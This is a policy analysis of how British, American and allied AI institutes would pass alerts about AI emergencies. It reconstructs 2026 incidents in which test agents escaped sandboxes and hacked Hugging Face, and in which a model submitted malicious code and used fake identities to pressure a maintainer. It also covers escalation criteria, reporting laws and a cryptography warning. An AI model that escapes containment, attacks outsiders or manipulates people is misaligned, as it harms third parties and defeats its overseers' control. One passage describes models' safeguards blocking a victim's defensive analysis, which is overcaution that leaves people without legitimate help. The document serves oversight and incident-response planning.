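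The fourth measure moved the lead role on AI further from CAISI. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). CAISI can contribute tests under its mandate to work with the intelligence agencies, but Clayton's agencies handle classified material by default, while CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified. If American officials came to discuss AI emergencies first in the task force, somebody would have to clear each fact for release before CAISI could pass it to the Network.

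### Who would take the call

Neither government has publicly named an office that other countries can call at any hour about an AI emergency. The table shows which bodies would most likely handle each of the four emergency tasks, judging by their mandates and their conduct in 2025 and 2026.

| Task | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving an alert | The NCSC for cyberattacks; no named office for other AI emergencies | The Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency for cyberattacks; no named office for others |
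| Triage | AISI, with the NCSC | CAISI for unclassified tests; defence, energy and intelligence agencies for the rest |
| Passing it on | Probably the Cabinet Office | Unclear: possibly the White House or the October task force |
| Ordering a response | Ministers and regulators | The White House, and the Commerce Department through export controls |

Suppose Singapore's institute discovers at 10 a.m. on a Sunday, when it is 2 a.m. in London, that criminals are using an American model to break into banks in several countries. Singapore's researchers know colleagues at AISI and have their mobile numbers. If one of them wakes up, that person can assess the logs and contact the NCSC, and AISI's department can call ministers together. Reaching someone at AISI depends on luck, but fairly few steps remain after that.

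In Washington it is 9 p.m. on Saturday. A researcher at CAISI could confirm the finding and knows whom to call at the company, which may be enough if the company agrees to act. If it refuses, the researcher has to go through NIST and the Commerce Department, or through the intelligence agencies and the task force. Singapore's officials can't tell from outside which route is faster. They might do better to bypass CAISI and use an embassy or an intelligence contact, but that call would reach someone with authority and perhaps nobody who could read the logs.

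### Closer to ministers, further from other members

Supporters of the turn to security can point to results in Britain. AISI's technical staff had briefed the prime minister in a letter on the growing risks of AI. In response, on 30 November 2026, Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the prime minister. An institute that studied bias in recruitment software might never have had such access to the prime minister. Security agencies also have staff with security clearance and secure communication lines, which a contact point needs to receive the most sensitive part of an alert.

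These ties may also determine which countries receive which information. In March 2026, Baroness Lloyd said that AISI shares information on capabilities "particularly closely" with Britain's security partners where it concerns common national security matters, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She named the United States and Singapore among the countries with formal agreements. Kyle had promised to share research with "our allies", and Kendall's list of "middle powers" consisted of France, Canada and Germany, which doesn't belong to the Network. Kenya is a member of the Network but isn't named in any of these statements.

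AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the renaming for a different reason. It saw AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory as a move towards using advanced AI in defence, and warned that such systems carry security risks. If AISI both tested these models and helped the armed forces use them, other governments would have more reason to suspect it of concealing a weakness so that Britain could exploit it.

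The renaming cannot explain all the secrecy, because under Thurnherr's framework even an institute with no ties to intelligence agencies would withhold much of the same information. The security ties add an order of priority among the members. In an emergency, a close intelligence partner might receive the full account at once, while Kenya might get a short version the next morning, even if the affected servers were in Nairobi.

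Burnham has promised to open AISI's expertise to other countries, which could soften this effect. The offer covers help with making advanced models safe and doesn't yet include an emergency contact point. Even so, an institute that had already helped Kenya test a model would find it easier to persuade Kenyan officials to disconnect a server in a later emergency.

CAISI's case is harder because the main source of distrust is its instruction to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American products, rather than its security ties. If CAISI sent an alert about an American model, it would be asking foreign governments to restrict one of those products. The instruction covers only "unnecessary" regulation, so it does not forbid such an alert. CAISI's officials would still have to persuade their superiors that the restriction was necessary, perhaps in the middle of the night and under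 pressure from a large company's lawyers.

The June order damaged trust in a different way. It showed that Washington could withdraw a dangerous model in less time than most governments need to arrange a meeting, and an emergency may require that speed. But it also showed foreign users that they could lose a service they depended on with almost no notice. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among thinkers on AI outside the United States, who urged their governments to respond. The Americans could easily have sent the other nine members a short message with the order, explaining the flaw in general terms. That would have given those members some evidence that the next sudden withdrawal was a safety measure.

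## Two incidents of July 2026 and who was told when

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents being tested had attacked outsiders. The OpenAI and AISI cases are documented well enough to trace who first noticed the event, whom they told, and how long that took.

### From the first alarm to the announcement

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Its researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to hack, and had confined the agents to a test environment without open internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, but an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the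 activity.

The dates in the table come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity. On-call staff trace it to a cyber test and advise that the test can continue. | OpenAI's responders |
| Sunday 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has compromised an internal service, and take it offline. | OpenAI's responders |
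| Monday 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to the company that makes the service's software. | The software company |
| Tuesday 7 July | Cyber tests resume. | OpenAI |
| Wednesday 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. | Apparently nobody |
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them. | Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it. | The public |
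| Friday 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. | Neither company knows the source |
| Sunday 19 July | Another alarm goes off, and OpenAI begins to stop the tests. | OpenAI's responders |
| Monday 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the link. | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| Tuesday 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | The public |

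All three alarms went off on weekends, one of them the day after Independence Day, and the break-in began on a Saturday. On 19 July, the alarm went off at 5:03 a.m. San Francisco time, and responders began stopping the tests at 10:37. In between, the agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's own systems.

The main bottleneck was detection. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. But when responders dealt with the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident response did not know that the agents were messaging one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alarm among the signals that OpenAI failed to act on, and the company accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

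Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gives a slightly different account of the discovery. Its sources said staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Reuters could not establish what had made them look. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. By either account, OpenAI took at least a week from the start of the break-in to recognise the agents as its own.

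### Who told which government

The earliest known warning to a government came from the victim, Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement agencies. One of Reuters' sources said Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the agents. At that stage, Hugging Face could only report that an unknown attacker had used an AI agent.

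OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It then briefed the Trump administration before making its public announcement, according to an unnamed source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own to hack another tech* (2026). If the source is right, the briefing took place within about a day of the discovery. On 23 July a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's main technology adviser, knew about the incident and was monitoring it (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)).

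Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes an official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the European Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Anthropic had announced on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cyber tests. The Commission's AI Office represents the EU in the Network, so at least one member learned of the incidents from the companies before the public did.

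Much less is known about the other members. In Britain, the AI minister spoke of "material national security risks", but neither AISI nor the National Cyber Security Centre had published anything on the breach when Information Matters published *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #7*. It is unclear whether OpenAI told AISI privately, or whether the American briefings included CAISI.

Outsiders also could not easily find out whether OpenAI had told the federal authorities. Combs, reporting for the Emirati newspaper The National, asked the FBI, the White House cyber office and OpenAI (*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). The FBI declined to comment and the other two had not replied by 23 July. On 31 July the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive to request a briefing of their own (House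 Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

### What a contact point could have changed

A contact point could not have changed anything on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff thought they were looking at a side effect of a test and so had no reason to call one.

By 5 July OpenAI had more to report. It told the software company about the flaw within a day and could have told CAISI at the same time. CAISI's staff had found flaws in another OpenAI agent the year before, so they might have questioned the decision to restart the tests on 7 July. But they would have known far less than the OpenAI employees who decided to go ahead. If developers reported every test that went wrong inside their own networks, a contact point would also receive many messages that needed no action.

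During the break-in, Hugging Face needed technical help more than a warning. Its engineers tried to analyse the attack with American AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used a Chinese model instead. OpenAI (2026) says it has since given Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence. A contact point that knew whom to ask at the American developers could perhaps have arranged such access over the weekend of the attack.

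The best opportunity came after 16 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch on 17 July, three days before they found the link, but OpenAI was asking as a worried customer. Once the companies compared evidence, they matched it quickly. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

On the 16th, an official at a contact point could have told every large developer that Hugging Face had reported an attack by an autonomous agent, listed the servers and accounts involved, and asked whether any were theirs. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by then, OpenAI might have recognised its agents three or four days sooner. That would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but the agents were still running at OpenAI and made their most serious advances into its systems on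 the 19th.

The FBI might have objected to such a query, since it would have shown evidence to companies that were possible suspects. The official would have needed the victim's consent and probably the investigators' too. A false lead would have done little harm, though, because a developer that found no match could have said so.

Both companies are based in the United States, so a single US contact point could have handled everything up to 20 July. The break-in is therefore stronger evidence for a national contact point than for an international network of them. Other countries still needed to know, because their institutes and companies were running similar tests. On 20 July OpenAI could have warned them that agents in such tests might attack real organisations.

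### Eight criteria for raising an incident abroad

Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria can be used to check whether officials should have raised the break-in internationally. An assessor works through the eight questions in order, and the result is international coordination, information sharing or no international response.

The ten cases they used to test the criteria show what each result means in practice. Five came out as needing coordination:

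- a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool
- Grok's sexualised deepfakes
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence
- a network of websites that fed disinformation into chatbots' training data

The two cases in the middle grade were an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Besides the alleged ricin plot, the cases that needed no response were the use of AI for military targeting and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The researchers set the school shooting case aside because AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. So a company's failure to pass on a warning does not count as an incident under these criteria, even if it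 matters to a contact point.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which the AI's part was easy to identify. Harm that built up gradually was harder to assess. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category, and both qualified only when the researchers assessed many small events together.

Gomez and colleagues also asked what an assessor could have known at different times. The table covers the Hugging Face break-in in the same way, using only what had come to light by each date.

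| Question | 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement | 20 July, after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was AI a cause? | Very probably | Yes |
| 2. Is this kind of incident out of scope? | No | No |
| 3. Did AI help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? | Unknown; criminals could be directing the agent | Yes, loss of control |
| 4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? | Unknown | Yes, with the compromise of 5 July |
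| 5. Has it caused severe harm? | Probably not | Probably not |
| 6. Does containing it require other countries? | Unknown | Probably not |
| 7. Has it done permanent damage with effects abroad? | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| 8. Is it a near miss that reveals a weakness elsewhere? | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Share information | Coordinate internationally |

The answer to the third question decides the result on 20 July, and the assessor could stop there because loss of control requires no proof of harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado justify this rule on the grounds that the time to intervene is short and that no single organisation can see the whole chain of events. The second reason fits this case closely, because for a week OpenAI did not know about the damage at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face did not know that the agents responsible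 were OpenAI's.

OpenAI could stop the tests on 19 July once it decided to, so a stricter assessor might object that it had not really lost control. But the break-in took place between 8 and 19 July, when nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the activity because nobody had noticed it.

The result for 16 July is more useful to a contact point. It depends on whether the incident counts as a near miss, which it fairly clearly does. The agents had gained enough access to alter Hugging Face's own software, which people download worldwide, although the company says it found no sign that anything malicious reached its users. Even without knowing who the attacker was, officials could have justified sending a short notice to other governments and a query to developers.

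The researchers acknowledge that other assessors may judge the case differently. An assessor who thought that criminals were probably behind the attack might have left it to the police.

### What the law required

The reporting laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. Three of the four require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the break-in met none of those three.

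The fourth kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside any test designed to bring it out, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find each condition debatable in this case. The agents broke the developer's rules, but they may have been using every available means to solve a task without hiding anything. The test was about hacking, so it arguably was not designed to produce deception. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

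A regulator would need the details that a report should provide to know whether such an incident is reportable. The reports require little more than a date and a short summary. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, likewise think the break-in fell below the states' thresholds, and add that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models. The federal framework on early access to models also contains no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

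The EU's position is less clear. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Gomez and colleagues find that all four categories of serious incident require actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the whole incident was exempt.

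| Rules | What triggers them | Did the break-in qualify? | Deadline, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez and colleagues' criteria | Loss of control, without proof of harm | Yes | Immediate |
| California's SB 53 | Harm, or deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Arguably not | 4 August |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, usually after harm | Unclear | 25 July for a cybersecurity breach |

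Both legal deadlines would have fallen after OpenAI's public announcement. The Commission also could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission anyway, perhaps because it would soon be able to fine them.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. In the German case that TNW describes, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times in two months. Outside researchers made the discovery public, and the Commission would not say when OpenAI had filed its report.

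Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid response for a small number of the most severe incidents and allow more time for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, so that engineers can concentrate on the fix. If a full report would interfere with that work, they suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later. A brief notice would have been enough on 20 July, because other testers needed to know that the agents had got out and that they should check their own tests, but not how the escape had happened.

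OpenAI is now drawing up its own rules on which kinds of model behaviour its staff must escalate and who may halt a test. It also wants to decide in advance who will coordinate notice to "affected parties", a term that would cover a company like Hugging Face but may not cover a government.

### AISI's own agents

On Saturday 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a cyber test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) began to act against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Staff ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

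In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*.

AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of finding it. The activity ended on Tuesday 28 July, so AISI presumably found it that day, up to three days after the first unauthorised action. AISI made the incident public a week later, on 4 August, calling it "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action" in a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that AISI also changed its testing procedures.

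The order in which AISI told everyone else is harder to establish. OpenAI received the findings at some point, since it has published its own account of what GPT-5.6 Sol did. It is unclear when AISI told Anthropic or the software maintainer, or whether the other nine Network members heard anything before the public did.

According to OpenAI, AISI had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and considered this a possible contributing factor. Unclear instructions may not fully explain what happened, though, because AISI found no unauthorised action in the other 112 runs.

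An alert would have had to go out before AISI settled the cause. But by the evening of 28 July AISI probably knew the facts that other testers needed: which model had done it, what it had tried to do, and under what conditions. With those facts, an institute running a similar test could have paused it that night.

The escalation criteria fit this incident poorly. The closest of the ten test cases, the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer, reached only the middle grade. Read literally, the rule on loss of control refers to the developer, but the developer, Anthropic, was not running this test. A contact point would need a rule that covers whoever is operating the system. The reporting laws have the same gap. California's law and the EU's AI Act place duties on companies that develop or provide models, and neither requires a testing institute to report its own incidents.

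### Can a possible source run the alert desk?

AISI's job is to find out what dangerous models can do, so it sometimes has to run them without safeguards. If it also ran Britain's contact point, its staff might have to decide whether a mistake by their colleagues was serious enough to report to nine foreign governments. An alert could embarrass the institute and the prime minister's department, to which it now belongs, and annoy a developer whose cooperation AISI needs.

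AISI's conduct is encouraging. It published exact numbers within a week and named its own instructions as a possible cause, which made it easy for the two companies to shift the blame. It could also act faster than OpenAI once it had found the problem, and no company had to decide first whether to tell the government. But being candid was fairly easy here, since every attack had failed. If AISI's staff had just helped an AI model damage a foreign hospital, they would be under much more pressure to wait for certainty before reporting it.

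Barring institutes from this work if they run dangerous tests would remove the conflict, but it would also exclude most of the people who can judge an alert. Moving the desk to another British office would only partly help, because that office would answer to the same government.

A simpler remedy is to take the decision away from the people involved. Members could agree to report any unauthorised action against a real outsider during a test, successful or not, to the national contact point and one other institute within 24 hours. The second institute would then triage the incident. If AISI's agents caused it, for example, Singapore's institute could assess the logs and recommend whether to warn the other members. Gomez and colleagues cite a comparable civil aviation rule as a precedent. It requires countries to investigate near misses, and the purpose is not to assign blame.

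The second institute would still depend on the first for its evidence, and some logs would contain classified material or company secrets. AISI might have to remove so much that Singapore could not reach a judgement. Even then, Singapore would know that an incident had happened and could ask questions about it, which nobody outside OpenAI could do before 20 July.

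## The cryptography warning of December 2026

In December 2026, American officials told their British partners about a discovery by AI companies. A British official confirmed this in public, whereas little is known about what governments told each other after the July incidents. The two governments used their cyber and intelligence agencies, so the case also tests the alternative of leaving AI alerts to those agencies instead of the Network.

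### What the companies found

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect internet traffic while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the remedy is to replace the affected methods. The replacements use different mathematics without these weaknesses. They are called post-quantum cryptography because they were designed to withstand future quantum computers.

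The companies told the US government before the public and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, and that the private talks began in the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

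CAISI was therefore among the first to know, if VandeHei is right. It is unclear what its staff did with the information.

The NSA also asked for a pause in AI-powered cryptography research. According to Reuters' sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all complied, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less certain that all three had. If Reuters' dates are correct, the NSA knew enough to request a pause at least one month before it warned the public, and probably closer to two.

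### From Washington to London

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency's guidance told them to remove several older encryption methods, including some that many websites use. The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) confirmed in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

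Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, told journalists on Thursday that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

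| When | Who learned of it | What they learned | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | NSA and CAISI | AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Private talks with the companies |
| By 3 December | NCSC | The discovery was new and affected methods in use | Classified channel from its American partner |
| By 3 December | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | Enough for its chief executive to call the matter urgent | A briefing; unclear from whom |
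| 2 December | The public | Some cryptography in use had a weakness | American agencies' announcements |
| 3 December | The public | The discovery was separate from research that Anthropic had just published | NCSC press briefing |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses separately | The companies' joint statement |

The companies' statement and the accounts by Martin and VandeHei do not mention AISI or the Network. It is unclear which other Network members the Americans briefed. Canada and Australia, close intelligence partners of the United States, may have heard at the same time as Britain. Any member government the Americans did not brief learned of the discovery from a press release, weeks after the NSA did.

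The warning concerned a long-term danger and nobody had to act within hours, so it was not an alert in the strict sense. The classified channel kept the information secret, but the case does not show how quickly the two agencies would have answered each other outside working hours.

### A warning with almost no details

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and neither they nor the agencies named the affected algorithms. Whitehouse would not tell journalists whether the threat involved quantum computers, and referred them to the NSA when they asked who had made the discovery.

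A message written under Thurnherr's sharing categories would have been similar, with a rough indication of severity and little else. That was enough to act on in this case because the advice is to replace the old methods with post-quantum ones, whichever algorithm is weak. A government asked to disconnect a foreign company's servers needs to know much more.

The lack of detail still caused trouble. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics used in post-quantum cryptography. Readers could easily have concluded that the NSA was recommending the methods Anthropic had just called into question. Whitehouse corrected this on 3 December, saying the two discoveries were "not in the same ballpark". NIST (2026) published a statement at 5:33 p.m. Washington time that day.

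In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) writes that NIST was confident in its post-quantum standards but named no weak algorithms and did not seem to address the secret findings. He describes how outside experts tried to work out what NIST had not said. One inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used in web encryption, might be open to an attack that needed no quantum computer. Another had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word cryptographers use more loosely than other people do. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) records that Cloudflare's chief executive told people to assume the warning covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", RSA being another long-established method. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the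 announcements.

Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption, though they still advised companies to change over quickly. Soghoian fears that companies will rush the change and bring down important systems.

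Withholding the algorithm's name protected it for only about two days if the experts guessed correctly. If they didn't, some companies may now be replacing the wrong systems first.

The organisations that knew more did not agree on the pace either. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own changeover forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should convert their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, although Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. The agency's *Cryptographic agility*, published the same day, told organisations that cryptography was developing faster than they were used to. Part of the gap may exist because an AI company can replace its systems faster than a hospital or a power grid can. A government without access to the findings has no good way to judge which date suits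 its own risks.

### The Five Eyes statement of June

Security partners had already issued another warning about AI that year. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies said the most advanced AI would "fundamentally" change attack and defence within months. They expected AI to shorten the time between someone discovering a software flaw and someone exploiting it.

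They addressed business leaders and recommended five steps: cut unnecessary connections, install security updates faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten control over who can log in, and test incident plans in advance. This was sensible general advice, not a response to a particular incident. Anyone could read it, so governments outside the alliance had the same text as those inside.

The two warnings show which countries are used to making statements together. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to both the Five Eyes and the Network. The other six Network members (the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) are outside the alliance. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but not to the Network.

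Cyber agencies do belong to wider networks. France and Japan, for example, took part in the International Watch and Warning Network's exercise in 2013. But Britain learned of the December discovery through a classified channel, and governments usually reserve such channels for a few close partners.

### The case for the security agencies

Security agencies have much of what an AI contact point would need, including secure lines, staff with security clearances and people on duty at night. They can also keep a secret, as the NSA and the companies did for months. This would ease Thurnherr's worry about leaks, the main reason for keeping reports of cyber incidents from the Network.

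VandeHei goes further and describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to attack-test the best models and to handle an encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters. This description understates the skills of CAISI, whose staff found serious flaws in an OpenAI agent in 2025, but CAISI is much smaller.

The NSA can also get companies to act, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on companies' goodwill even to test a model. Reuters reported that three of the world's leading AI developers stopped a line of research because the NSA asked them to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide "who sees what when" in such research.

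In Britain, the route also meant that a knowledgeable official could speak to the press within a day. Whitehouse distinguished between the two discoveries and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. He could do this because the NCSC both receives secret information and advises the public.

### A codebreaker as the source

The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so other governments have reason to ask when it learned of a weakness and what it did in the meantime. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If it did know, companies could have started replacing the affected methods earlier, and avoided the rush, had it told them.

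Soghoian has no evidence that this happened, but earlier episodes help explain the suspicion. Former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency had put back doors into hardware and standards. In 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software, and had used it. The NSA denied this. A foreign official who remembers either episode might hesitate to follow the agency's advice on which encryption to adopt, even when the advice is good.

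Independent experts could settle such doubts if they had access to the findings. By 4 December, four days after Anthropic published some of its research, outside cryptographers had assessed that work and judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. They could not assess the secret discoveries. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have agreed to keep them secret and would lose access if they spoke. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the formation of a new group of cryptography researchers at the end of November. The group might provide a second opinion, but only if somebody shows its members the secret work.

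Access may narrow further. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency the first look at significant findings. One source said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

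If the government adopted such rules, no one at a Korean or Kenyan institute that wanted to check an American warning could see the evidence. AISI's staff might get an exception because of the institute's ties to security agencies. Soghoian, quoted in the same story, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway. If he is right, the next such discovery could come from a country with no duty or wish to tell the NSA.

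### Which emergencies fit this route

A cyber agency is close to ideal for handling a weakness in cryptography. The weakness threatens computer networks, the agency knows who runs the important ones, and its staff understand the flaw and the remedy. The agency is nearly as well suited to handling hacking done with the help of an AI model, although somebody still has to ask the developer what the model can do and how to cut off the attackers' access.

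Loss of control fits less well. American agencies have already worked on it under the name "super intelligence control incidents". In October, the NSA, CISA and a NIST centre published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The centre is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so it is probably CAISI under a new title. Any cyber agency would recognise the NSA's examples, such as agents that steal data or break into systems without permission.

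NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) warns that control incidents and cyber incidents are "not coextensive". A cyber incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble and the target may be something else. An agent might make unauthorised payments, contact strangers or move machinery without breaking into anything, and a cyber agency's monitoring may not detect any of this.

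The Hugging Face break-in was both kinds of incident. A cyber agency could have helped Hugging Face block the attackers and trace the servers. But it could have predicted what the agents would try next only with help from people who had watched similar agents, and most of those people work at the developers and the institutes.

The October guidance asks companies to notify the government, but none of its ten headings covers notifying foreign governments. Domestic arrangements are also unfinished. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

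A biological hazard fits worst. Suppose AISI finds that a model anyone can download gives beginners accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The NCSC could send its partners a classified message within minutes, but the officials who receive it would mostly be experts in networks and cryptography, and could not judge whether the instructions would work in a laboratory. They would have to find biologists and health officials with the right clearances, or get permission to tell people who have none, such as the companies that sell made-to-order DNA. No security update would remove the danger, and the model could be on computers in countries that never received the message.

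| Emergency | Fit with the security route | What the route would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in widely used cryptography | Good | Partners outside the inner circle; independent checks |
| Criminals or spies hacking with an AI model | Good | Detailed knowledge of the model |
| Theft of a model's weights | Fairly good | Test results showing how dangerous the model is |
| Loss of control over an agent | Partial | Experience of how agents behave; sight of harm outside computer networks |
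| A model that helps people make biological weapons | Poor | Biologists, health agencies and a message that people without clearances can read |

In the last case, the security agencies could still investigate anyone suspected of using the model, and could take the first call while other offices were closed. But an alert about a virus has to reach a health ministry, and nearly every country already has a contact for that under the International Health Regulations. Those officials would know how to respond to an outbreak, but would need an AI institute to tell them whether the model could cause one.

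## China's absence and the American proposal for an alert channel

China is not in the Network, and the classified route that carried the cryptography warning to London does not extend to Beijing. But Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models and release many of them for anyone to download. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents, which raises the question of whether the Network could use it.

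### Why China is outside the Network

China did not sign the Seoul Statement, from which the Network grew. Kenya did not sign it either and still became a founding member, so this can't fully explain China's absence. It is unclear whether any government proposed inviting China in 2024, or has since suggested making it an observer.

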